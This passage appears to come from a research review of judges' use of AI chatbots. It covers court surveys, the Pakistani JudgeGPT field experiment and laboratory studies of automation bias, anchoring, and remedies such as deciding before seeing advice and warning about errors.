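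Strict rules may widen this gap. One judge wrote that anyone caught using AI would probably lose their job, and another that citing a hallucinated case is "a terminable offense". Such threats discourage careless use, but they also discourage a clerk from mentioning that a paragraph came from a chatbot. Questions about AI use in chambers also miss AI's influence from outside. One judge reported using no AI but receiving research findings from a spouse who did.

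Self-reports about checking are even weaker evidence. At the start of the Colombian course, only 3.6% of chatbot users said they used answers without any verification or correction. At the end, after weeks of learning that they should check, 1.3% said so. The most common answer at the start, chosen by 53%, was that they used the chatbot to understand a subject and then wrote their own text, but they may not have confirmed what they had learned. Someone who checks badly would also truthfully report checking. Chat logs, such as those from a field experiment with judges in Pakistan, at least record what a judge asked without relying on the judge's memory or candour.

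### Whether summarising is low risk

Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) lists summarising depositions, exhibits and briefs among acceptable uses, along with proofreading and routine administrative orders. Several judges in the Northwestern survey also approve of using AI to summarise. One said that having AI summarise trial transcripts and find particular testimony is "a huge time saver", provided it works only from a closed set of documents. Another discourages AI for legal analysis but encourages it for summarising data.

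They have a reasonable case, because the judge has the original and can check any statement in the summary against it. Clerks have always summarised files, and they miss things too. One judge in the survey reported having 3,500 to 5,500 cases open at a time. With that many cases, the realistic alternative to an AI summary may be a hurried skim, and none of these surveys measured which leaves out more.

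Other judges in the survey disagreed, and one insisted that nothing replaces reading what the parties submit. Another said a colleague's AI summary of a transcript had included a witness who never testified, though this account is second-hand. A judge can catch an invented witness fairly easily by searching the transcript for the name, but wouldn't know what to search for if the summary left something out.

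An omission from a summary can decide a case. Suppose a civil claim depends on whose account is more likely to be true, and the record contains three independent pieces of evidence for each side, each of which doubles the odds in favour of the party it supports. The odds are then even. If the summary leaves out one of the claimant's pieces, the odds become 2 to 1 against her, and the apparent probability that her account is true falls from 50% to 33%. She loses, although every sentence in the summary is accurate. If the record had five pieces for her and one against, the same omission would lower the probability only from 94% to 89%, and she would still win. Summarising is therefore much riskier in close cases, and a judge who has not read the record may not know that a case is close.

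Emphasis can have a similar effect even when nothing is left out. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, says that bias is harder to detect than an invented citation. In *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026), she gives the example of a question about employment discrimination law. The answer may draw more on articles written from the employer's side, because large firms publish more, which produces "a subtle tilt in perspective". She counters this by asking for contrary views. That would also help with summaries, but a judge still could not be sure that the second answer included everything the first one missed.

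The risk of using an AI summary depends largely on when the judge reads the original. One Colombian respondent used AI to summarise testimony only after listening to and transcribing it. The summary then serves as an aid to memory, and the respondent can more easily notice a gap. "Low risk" is a fair description of that practice, but not of using a summary to avoid reading the file. The Northwestern survey covered both uses with a single option, "Summarize text or audio".

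### Users and known cases

If the Northwestern percentages held for all 1,738 federal judges, about 1,070 would have used AI at work and 390 would use it at least weekly. In 2025, two federal judges, Neals and Wingate, publicly acknowledged AI errors in their orders, which is one known case for about every 535 users, or every 195 weekly users.

These ratios suggest that public embarrassment is rare, but they are not error rates. They compare orders with people, many of whom only search Westlaw or look up background facts. In both known cases the AI user was an intern or a clerk, so the judge might not have counted as a user. The biggest problem is that the surveys don't show what share of faulty orders come to light. Two known cases imply about four in total if half come to light, but about 200 if only one in a hundred does.

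The surveys give firmer evidence about disclosure. In the Colombian council's survey, 18% of those who described how they used AI said they drafted substantive texts with it, such as legal arguments. If all 920 users answered that question, that is about 165 people, an estimate that assumes nothing about the tens of thousands who did not reply. Some of these 165 may have been writing something other than rulings, but even if only one in ten was drafting rulings, they would outnumber the handful of Colombian judges known to have quoted a chatbot in a decision.

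## The field experiment with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a lottery decided which trial judges in Pakistan got access to JudgeGPT, a purpose-built court assistant, and what training came with it. The 1,559 participants came from 118 district courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges. Chat logs from the experiment show what judges asked the tool. Districts with more trained users resolved more cases, and appeals did not rise. The experiment provides much less evidence about how well the judges supervised the tool.

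Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending there in 2024. The country's Supreme Court endorsed using AI to support judges but not to replace them, in a decision that IPRI (2025), a Pakistani policy institute, dates to March 2025. The court also told judges to verify any references they get from JudgeGPT.

### How JudgeGPT finds its sources

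JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. The researchers connected it to 943 statutes and 128,292 rulings from 1900 to 2024, and split each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens (the word-sized pieces a model processes). When a judge asks a question, the system chooses search terms, ranks the passages by how well their words match those terms, and adds the ten best to the question. The model answers from those passages and from its own training. Footnotes in the answer link to the sources, and the model has a hidden instruction to cite only cases it has been given.

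A search that matches words can miss a ruling that makes the same point in different terms, even with a legal database. It can also return a passage that states a rule but leaves out an exception that comes later in the ruling. The footnotes show judges where to check, but Mehmood and colleagues don't report how often judges opened them or how often JudgeGPT's answers were wrong.

### Three groups from two lotteries

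| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | 56 | 212 |
| Generic training with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | – | – |

Both courses had six 90-minute Zoom lectures, with assignments. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. Giving the control group a course was a good choice, because otherwise any difference between the groups might have come from the attention, the lectures or the certificate.

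The three groups came from two rounds of sign-ups, each with its own lottery. According to a design document the team filed in October 2024, also titled *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up first. A lottery in February 2024 gave 487 of them access at once and the other 492 access in September. Another 580 judges then asked to join, and a second lottery in October divided them into 218 with targeted training, 180 with generic training and access, and the 182 controls.

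All the controls were therefore late volunteers, who reported somewhat lighter workloads and less confidence in their legal research than the first volunteers. The fairest comparison is between the 218 and the 182, who went through the same lottery. In that comparison, targeted training raised the share of judges who often use generative AI by about 8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing all the targeted judges with the controls gives an estimate of about 13 points, which is statistically significant. The two results don't contradict each other, because the smaller comparison has less power to detect an effect. But the larger comparison mixes the effect of training with differences between early and late volunteers.

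### How much the judges used AI

The gap between 212 prompts and 25 overstates how much training increased everyday use. The targeted course included assignments that required AI, so some of the prompts were homework, and most of the targeted judges had access for longer. But the gap remains when the researchers count from the week each judge got access. By week 40, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each, and those with generic training fewer than 50.

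Of about 1,500 accounts, 692 were active in March 2025, but only 234 were by May 2026. The judges may have lost interest or moved to newer commercial chatbots as GPT-4 aged.

Many judges in the control group used other AI tools, although they had no access to JudgeGPT. Before the trial, only about a quarter of all participants said they were familiar with language models. In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control judges reported using "GPT or other AI systems" in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Detection software also classified about 15% of the text in their opinions as AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, but this result is consistent with the survey.

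The trial therefore compares judges who had JudgeGPT, and perhaps other tools too, with judges who had only the other tools. It can't show what happens when judges who use no AI start using it. This matters most for the quality of rulings, because the trial would have found no difference if JudgeGPT had lowered quality in one group as much as general-purpose chatbots had lowered it in the other.

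### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

A language model sorted the judges' conversations by task and by the judge's apparent intention, using what the judges typed but not JudgeGPT's answers. The table gives the average share of each task across 805 judges. A conversation could include more than one task.

| Task | Average share of a judge's conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal question | 39.7% | Must a plaintiff appear in person to file a family suit? |
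| Improving a text | 16.7% | Fix the grammar in a judgment |
| Writing a new text | 15.2% | Draft a bail order |
| Finding sources | 11.8% | Find precedents on adverse possession |
| Help with the outcome | 7.8% | Decide a dispute between two brothers over a business |
| Summarising or questioning a supplied document | 4.2% | Summarise a High Court order |
| Critiquing arguments | 1.5% | Identify weaknesses in a judgment's reasoning |

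The classification of prompts by the judge's intention is more relevant to oversight. Nearly 60% of prompts sought information about the law. In about a fifth, the judge had already made the choices and wanted the tool to carry them out, for example by drafting an order for an acquittal. Another fifth were what Mehmood and colleagues call substantive delegation, in which the judge supplies the facts and asks the model to choose the outcome, produce the reasons or write the order with little further guidance. One judge asked whether an accused smuggler was entitled to bail. In the dispute between the brothers, the judge described both sides' claims and asked, "what should be fate of case?"

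JudgeGPT's accounts held about 135,000 conversations between March 2024 and May 2026. If a fifth of them were delegation throughout that period, the total would be about 27,000. Some of those were course exercises or tests by the organisers, but the number is still far larger than the number of judges who quoted a chatbot in a published ruling. Almost no federal judges in the American survey said they used AI to make decisions, although the survey's figure is a share of judges and the JudgeGPT figure is a share of requests.

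The rate measures what judges requested, which may be a poor guide to whether they or the chatbot decided the cases. A judge may ask for an outcome after privately reaching one, as Munir did with his bail order in 2023, and the classification would reflect only the request. A judge may also read the answer and reject it. But a judge who asks a seemingly neutral question about bail law and applies the answer without checking it has let the chatbot settle the decisive point, even though the classifier would count the question as seeking information.

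Judges seldom used JudgeGPT to test their own thinking. The average judge sought feedback on a draft, a decision or a line of reasoning in only about 4% of conversations.

### How training changed the requests

Compared with generic training, targeted training led judges to ask more often for text improvement and summaries, and less often for answers to open legal questions. It also increased the share of tasks in which the judge had already made the choices. Mehmood and colleagues show these effects in charts, including one in the appendix, but don't give exact figures. The appendix chart is labeled as a comparison with the control group, which must be a mistake, since the controls had no access and sent no prompts.

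The shift away from open questions is probably good for accuracy, because a judge can see at once whether a corrected sentence still means what she intended but has to do research to verify a general answer about the law. The shift towards summaries is less clearly safe, although the course presented summarising as a low-risk use. In an August 2026 IEEE Spectrum article that Telkom University reposted, one participating judge said that instead of reading ten pages of a precedent, they now ask JudgeGPT for "the crux". Using a summary in place of the original like this is riskier than reading both.

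According to the same article, training lowered the proportion of delegated prompts. Their number probably still rose, because trained judges used the tool so much more. Trained judges sent nearly all the prompts in the logs, so their delegation rate was roughly the overall rate of about a fifth, which comes to about 40 delegated prompts per trained judge by week 40. Judges with generic training had sent fewer than 50 prompts per judge by then, and about four in five of those would have had to be delegated to match that number. Teaching judges to use a tool responsibly can therefore increase the number of decisions that depend on it.

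### From individual judges to whole districts

Pakistan's judicial statistics count resolved cases by district, so the researchers could not compare the output of one judge who had JudgeGPT with that of another who did not. For each district, they divided the number of judges who had received access and targeted training in March 2024 by the number of judges serving there before the trial. They then fitted an equation to four years of data from 118 districts, which in simplified form is

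cases resolved = β × (trained share, in 2024 only) + district's usual level + national change that year + staffing

The coefficient β, estimated at 9,239, is the predicted number of extra cases a year if all of a district's judges were trained rather than none. In the median district, about 20% of judges were in the trained group, which gives 0.2 × 9,239, or about 1,848 extra cases a year. This is 6.3% of the average of 29,201 cases per district.

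This method estimates the trial's effect by comparing how much districts with many trained judges improved in 2024 with how much districts with few did. The lottery only partly justifies this, because a district's share of trained judges depends on how many volunteered as well as on how many volunteers the lottery picked. For example, two districts might each have 20 judges. In one, eight volunteer and the lottery picks four. In the other, nobody volunteers. Their trained shares are 20% and zero, entirely because judges volunteered in one district and not in the other. A court with many volunteers may also have a more energetic chief judge, or may be trying other ways to clear its backlog.

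Comparing districts with the same share of volunteers would isolate the part of the trained share that the lottery decided. The published estimates account for the numbers of judges and vacancies but not volunteers. In the method's favour, Mehmood and colleagues found no clear relationship between the trained share and the districts' earlier caseloads or staffing, and little sign that high-share and low-share districts were already diverging. But the national number of resolved cases rose from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024, so a few earlier years are a weak guide to what would have happened without the tool.

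The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In an average district of 20 judges, the estimate implies that each trained judge resolved about 462 more cases a year, a third more than before, yet trained judges did not report working longer hours. They had sent roughly 200 prompts each by the end of 2024, including homework, so each prompt would have to account for more than two extra resolved cases. This is possible, since a judge can reuse one good draft in dozens of similar cases, and the course may have taught useful habits that the logs don't record. The 492 judges who got access in September 2024 may also have added to the totals in many of the same districts. But it seems at least as likely that part of the gain came from other differences between districts.

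Two details in the appendix add to the doubt. When the researchers used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of their share, the effect stayed positive but became much less certain. The summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of judges trained, although a share can't be greater than 1. If this is more than a labelling error, a few districts could be driving the result.

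David Autor, an economist at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum that the 6.3% was credible and likely to grow as judges use the tool more. The direction may well be right, but Ash and Mehmood (2024), who registered the trial that January, also as *Courts of Tomorrow*, listed the number of resolved cases only as a secondary outcome, to study if the data became available. Their planned main measure of productivity was whether judges expected AI to make them more productive.

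### Why the fall in appeals is only suggestive

Faster rulings could be worse, so the researchers also looked at appeals, which averaged 19.4 per 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure to the training, the estimated fall is about 0.17 appeals per 1,000, less than 1% of that average.

If the tool had no effect on appeals, a difference at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time (p = 0.082). Testing several outcomes makes a chance difference more likely, and after one standard correction for this the figure is 46%. A less strict correction gives 4%. Mehmood and colleagues reasonably call the result suggestive. There is stronger evidence that appeals did not rise much. Taken at face value, the 95% range for a district where every judge had the training runs from 1.8 fewer appeals per 1,000 cases to 0.1 more. That range depends on the same comparison between districts as the estimate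 of resolved cases, so it has the same weaknesses.

The appeal rate could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to quality. The extra cases may have been simple ones that nobody wanted to appeal. Some appeals may also have come too late to be counted, since a party who loses in December may not appeal until January. Suppose resolved cases rise by 6.3% and the losing parties in the extra cases appeal at the usual rate, but 15% of those additional appeals arrive after the year's count has closed. The measured rate then falls by about 0.17 per 1,000, the same as the estimated effect, with no change in the rulings.

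Even a perfect count of appeals would measure mistakes only indirectly, because losing parties don't notice every error and can't always afford to appeal. The count would also include hopeless appeals along with justified ones. Reversals would be a better sign of error, but the researchers can't observe them yet because the High Courts may take years to decide these cases.

The appeals in these figures go to other judges within the district courts and reach fewer than 2% of resolved cases (19.4 per 1,000). Some other cases go to the High Courts, but in most cases the first judge's check is the only one.

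### The quality of the written opinions

The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that participating judges wrote before and after the courses. They had the model GPT-5-mini compare pairs of opinions by the same judge, without telling it which came first, and choose the better one for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. The model chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training, and in 42% for judges in the control group. The difference is only marginally significant.

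Two experienced Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs to test the model's judgement. Leaving out ties, the model agreed with the lawyers' pooled ratings 70.6% of the time, while the lawyers agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. Random choice would give 50%. When the two lawyers chose the same opinion, the model agreed with them 75.9% of the time. On this evidence, the model judges legal writing nearly as well as another lawyer would, though neither is very consistent.

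That does not rule out a bias in favour of the trained judges. Their later opinions contained more AI-generated text, and a model may give higher ratings to text written in the style of another model. Its ratings could match the lawyers' on 70% of pairs and still favour AI-polished prose in the remaining 30%. To check for this, the researchers could compare the model's ratings with the lawyers' separately for opinions with a lot of AI text and opinions with little.

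The sample is a bigger problem. The quality comparison covers only 259 of the 1,559 judges, who submitted the opinions themselves through their courses. The original registration instead describes a random sample of judgments supplied by the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. Judges who choose what to hand in will probably leave out orders they wrote in a hurry, and those who had just finished a course on AI drafting may have chosen differently from the others.

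Readability, which the researchers calculated from sentence length and the number of long words, stayed the same. So did scores for biased language about women and religion, though the margins of error were wide. References to statutes and precedents fell by an estimated 2.9 per opinion, while the control group averaged 7.4. The margin of error includes zero, but a joint test suggests that access changed the number of references in at least one of the two groups that had it (p = 0.037). Fewer references could mean tighter writing or thinner research, and the count doesn't distinguish a decisive precedent from an irrelevant one.

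The bigger limitation is that the lawyers and the model saw only the opinions. Suppose a ruling states that a tenant stopped paying rent in March because JudgeGPT misread a receipt that shows payment until June. If the ruling sets out its facts clearly, cites the right statute and reasons well from the false date, a reader without the case file would rate it highly. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University in Australia, told IEEE Spectrum that the trial shows judges can handle more cases more quickly, but does not clearly show that "the quality of justice is better".

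### Whether the judges caught wrong answers

None of these measures shows whether judges noticed when JudgeGPT was wrong. That would require identifying its wrong answers and checking what the judges did with them. Laboratory experiments do this by planting errors and counting how many people accept them. In the Pakistani trial, nobody sorted the answers into right and wrong, so over-reliance cannot be calculated.

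If 5% of JudgeGPT's answers were wrong, the trial's published results might look almost the same whether judges caught nine in ten of the errors or only three in ten. In either case, the judges would save time and write readable opinions, and most of the losing parties would never learn what the tool got wrong. However, seven times as many errors would get into rulings at the lower catch rate.

The researchers already have much of the data they would need to tell the two apart. The logs contain both the judges' prompts and JudgeGPT's answers. Ash and Mehmood wrote in their registration that they could match a judge's rulings with the text the chatbot had given that judge, "to understand when and how judges used those outputs". The 2026 paper does not report such a match. The team could take a random sample of answers, have Pakistani lawyers mark the wrong ones without seeing the rulings,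 and then check whether each mistake appears in the judge's final text. A simpler first step would be to look up every citation in the opinions they collected and report how many are real and support the point they are cited for.

Such a study would still miss some errors, because a chatbot's wrong answer can persuade a judge to refuse bail even if the order repeats none of its sentences. But the study would measure whether judges correct the chatbot's errors, which the count of resolved cases cannot do.

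### What carries over to general-purpose chatbots

The clearest lesson for other courts is that judges with a legal research tool will also ask it to make decisions. The judges in Pakistan did so even after a course on the tool's limits, and on a system whose logs the organisers could read. A judge using a private ChatGPT account, where no organiser can read the logs, may be less cautious. Pakistan's rate of about a fifth may not hold elsewhere, because its judges have heavy caseloads and little research or drafting support. A judge with two clerks would have less need to ask a chatbot for an order.

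The finding that training increases AI use may also apply elsewhere, but judges don't need a court's help to start, since more than half of the control group used AI often without access to JudgeGPT. If a court declines to provide a tool, its judges may use commercial ones instead.

The results on speed and quality are harder to apply to commercial chatbots. JudgeGPT searches Pakistani law, is instructed to cite only what it has been given, and links to its sources. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Mehmood said that commercial chatbots had done poorly on questions of Pakistani law and often invented cases. Newer ones can search the web and are more capable than GPT-4, so they may do better, but the trial did not test them. If a chatbot without a legal database gives more wrong answers, a judge has to catch more of them to reach the same result, with fewer links to help her. The trial did not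 estimate how many she would catch with either tool.

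## Experiments on whether people correct wrong machine advice

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter plants errors in the machine's advice and can count how many of them people accept, which the Pakistani trial could not measure. Most participants have been students, doctors or people recruited online. Research on real judges mostly concerns risk scores, which the judges often ignore.

### How experimenters count over-reliance

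Experimenters test for commission errors by having the machine recommend something that other evidence in front of the participant contradicts. They test for omission errors by setting up the machine so that it does not flag a problem the participant could see by looking.

The share of wrong advice that people accept is a crude measure of over-reliance, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a tutoring experiment, counts every wrong answer as over-reliance if the AI's suggestion on that question was also wrong. By this count, tutors who saw only the AI's label over-relied on 66% of the questions where the AI was wrong, and online participants on 76%. People who saw no suggestions did significantly better but still got some of these questions wrong, so only the difference between the groups can be attributed to the advice.

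Another method is to have people answer alone first and then show them the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to calculate how often people switched when they were wrong and the machine was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the machine was wrong. An ideal supervisor would score 100% on both measures. Someone who accepts all the advice would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who ignores it would score the reverse.

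For numbers such as prison terms, experimenters can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

shift = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In the earlier burglary example, the judge rejects the chatbot's eight years but settles on five instead of three, so the shift is 2/5, or 0.4.

Overall accuracy can hide all of this. Imagine two reviewers who each check 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 50 are wrong.

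| | Approves nearly everything | Checks carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 945 of 950 | 900 of 950 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Correct decisions overall | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 90% | 10% |

The careless reviewer has a better overall score than the careful one, as would someone who approved all 1,000 answers without reading them. The careful reviewer sends back 45 more good answers for another look, which takes time, but also catches 40 more false answers that could otherwise end up in rulings.

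### The flight simulator and the tissue samples

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and half of the students had the computer's help. The computer failed to report six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

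Of the six events the aid failed to mention, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18, while students with it missed 2.44. The latter also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Students with the aid made these errors even though they underestimated its accuracy, estimating that it was right about 82% of the time when it was actually right 94% of the time.

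Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.7 correct responses out of 100, against 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer right on the 12 where it failed. If people kept behaving this way, the aid would stop improving overall scores once it failed on about one event in five. A court could reasonably find such a tool useful on average and still have a serious problem with the cases in which it fails.

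Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether an AI's advice still influences people after it is withdrawn. Participants classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, and for one type of image a fictitious AI always gave the wrong label. In the second of three experiments, with 199 people, those who saw the AI's labels got 35% of these images wrong, compared with 6% for those working alone. After the AI was switched off, the first group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the second. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% once the AI was switched off, although four in five participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar pattern in other tasks.

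If this applies to judges, withdrawing a faulty chatbot from a court would not immediately undo its effects. But the participants had learned their classification rule minutes earlier, whereas a judge with twenty years of bail hearings has firmer habits to return to.

### Doctors, teachers and law students with language models

Chanda and colleagues ran one of the most informative recent experiments, because it gave professionals advice in the form that legal research tools use, an answer with linked sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

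Before giving a final answer, the physicians rated whether each citation supported the model's answer. Their reliance differed sharply with that rating.

| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, model right: switched | Physician right, model wrong: held firm |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

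When the model was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may also have read the citation more generously. Still, the result is a warning for courts that rely on links to real cases to solve hallucination, because a chatbot can misreport a real case, as the CorMedix opinion showed.

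Experience helps people catch wrong machine advice, but even experts often miss it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested trained pathology experts and found that they relied more on the AI under time pressure, while professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes evidence that people defer more as an answer gets harder to check. A judge with thousands of open cases faces both time pressure and answers that are hard to check.

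Doctors also fail to use good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than those with conventional resources, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. Over-reliance is therefore only part of the problem, and a remedy that makes people reject all advice would not be an improvement.

The evidence from law is thinner. Robbie (2025), in *People prefer AI for legal advice over lawyers, study finds*, reports on three experiments with a total of 288 people. When participants did not know who had written the legal advice, they were more willing to act on a chatbot's than on a lawyer's. The experiments measured the advice's appeal to people who need it, not whether they would notice an error. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about how much they verify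 AI output. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. Encountering fabrications may teach students to check, but students who check more will also find more of them.

No one appears to have published an experiment that plants errors in a chatbot's advice to sitting judges. The estimates from doctors and students don't necessarily apply to judges, particularly because the best evidence on judges and machines suggests the opposite pattern.

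### Judges often ignore risk scores

Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that estimates whether an accused person will miss court or be arrested again before trial. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), it was the first field trial of its kind and covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the score in some cases and not in others. When they had it, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But the two groups of cases did not differ significantly in how often judges released people who went on to reoffend or restricted people who would not have.

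The 70% figure doesn't measure over-reliance. If the judges would have made the recommended decision in 65% of cases without seeing the score, the score changed very little. The comparison with the control group is much better evidence, and it suggests that the score had little effect on the quality of decisions.

The other studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review support the same conclusion. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. A meta-analysis of observational studies of real courts found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence on judges shrank over time, whereas we would expect it to grow if judges were gradually handing over their judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the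 evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias.

Judges who override a risk score do not always improve on it. In a study of 62 judges, some beat the algorithm when they departed from it, apparently because they paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Others did worse than the algorithm and were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct. In Virginia, departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. In the Wisconsin trial, however, the Public Safety Assessment recommended cash bail too readily compared with the judges, so some of their overrides probably spared defendants an unnecessary burden.

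Judges do follow some kinds of recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail in which judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on what the prosecutor proposed.

Prison officials in Catalonia have been far more compliant with a score. They use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Yet only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove that the officials were wrong to agree, since a person can be a high risk and never reoffend. The procedure may explain part of the contrast with Wisconsin. Officials in Catalonia confirm or modify an assessment that RisCanvi has already made, whereas an American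 judge receives a score along with everything else about the case and still has to make the decision.

### Why a draft may have more influence than a score

A chatbot's draft order puts a judge in a position closer to the Catalan official's. Ignoring a risk score makes no extra work for her, since she would have written the order herself anyway, but if she rejects a draft she has to write one. The chatbot also selects and orders the facts and supplies the reasons, so she could disagree with the draft's conclusion and still adopt its account of what happened.

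Research on anchoring makes this worry plausible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring, and Thomson Reuters describes a study that found anchoring and framing effects among 167 US federal magistrate judges. Englich and colleagues (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice to produce a prosecutor's sentencing demand. Those who rolled the higher number gave longer sentences, although they knew it came from dice. The Maryland study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations suggests a similar, though uneven, effect in real courts.

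These experiments concern numbers, and a draft order that proposes eight years for a burglary also contains one, so it should anchor a judge at least as strongly as a bare figure. It is less certain that well-written reasons add to the effect. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues but does not test that an AI draft is the most seductive anchor imaginable because it looks like a lawyer's work. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the extra pull of fluent language a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly. The closest evidence is the effect of citations on the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, but no group in that study saw the answer without sources.

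A judge might instead catch errors more easily in a draft than in a score, because a draft states facts and reasons that she can compare with the case file, while a score gives her nothing to check. Whether those reasons reveal an error or persuade her to accept it probably depends on whether she makes that comparison.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give four groups of judges the same case file. Three groups would also get the same wrong recommendation, one as a score, one as a one-line answer and one as a finished draft, while the fourth would get no advice. If 30% of judges accepted the error as a score and 45% as a draft, about 160 judges per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The Pakistani trial recruited more than twice as many judges as all four groups combined would need.

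Until someone runs such a test, the findings on risk scores offer little reassurance about chatbots. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately excluded document generation and legal research tools from their review.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's is the remedy with the best experimental support. Agudo and colleagues asked laypeople in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants from witness testimony, with help from a fictitious AI. In their first experiment, 150 people judged three cases, and in the last case the AI contradicted the testimony. Some people saw the AI's assessment before judging and others saw it afterwards. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before judging.

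Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the same idea with text from a language model. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing a recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate error, written in professional-sounding prose.

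When the advice was misleading, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.91 times as high for people who had decided first (95% interval 1.41 to 2.59). For example, if 40% of answers in the other group were fully correct, about 56% would be in the group that decided first. Those who decided first were also much less likely to reproduce the misleading recommendation in full. When the advice was good, deciding first made no statistically significant difference, though the estimate suggested a small loss (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.60 to 1.13). People who have already committed to an answer may be slower to accept a correction. Any such loss would matter more with an accurate tool than it did here, where half of Yan's recommendations were wrong.

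Deciding before seeing the machine's advice gives people only partial protection against wrong advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered alone before seeing the model's answer, and many still gave up correct answers when the citations looked good. Practising without the machine on earlier cases doesn't seem to help much either, so the initial judgment probably has to concern the same case. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, people first classified 40 images alone, with an error rate of 7% on the difficult type. Their error rate on that type was 37% once the biased AI began advising them.

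For a judge, this would mean writing down a provisional outcome and the main reasons before opening the chatbot. This is hard to combine with the most popular uses of chatbots. A judge who asks for a summary because she has no time to read the file can't form a view of the case first.

### Warnings

Many courts rely on warnings, which cost almost nothing. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the tissue task with 175 students and varied what the students were told about the AI's accuracy. Students told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the images it mislabelled. The rate was 20% among those given the equivalent statement that 80% were correct, and 29% among those told neither. The clearest difference was between the first and last groups, and it was significant only in the second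 half of the AI-assisted phase. In a later experiment, students given a general warning still made more errors than students who worked without the AI.

The students without a warning followed the AI even though they had a good idea of how often it was wrong. Afterwards, they estimated that it had erred 22% of the time, which was close to the truth.

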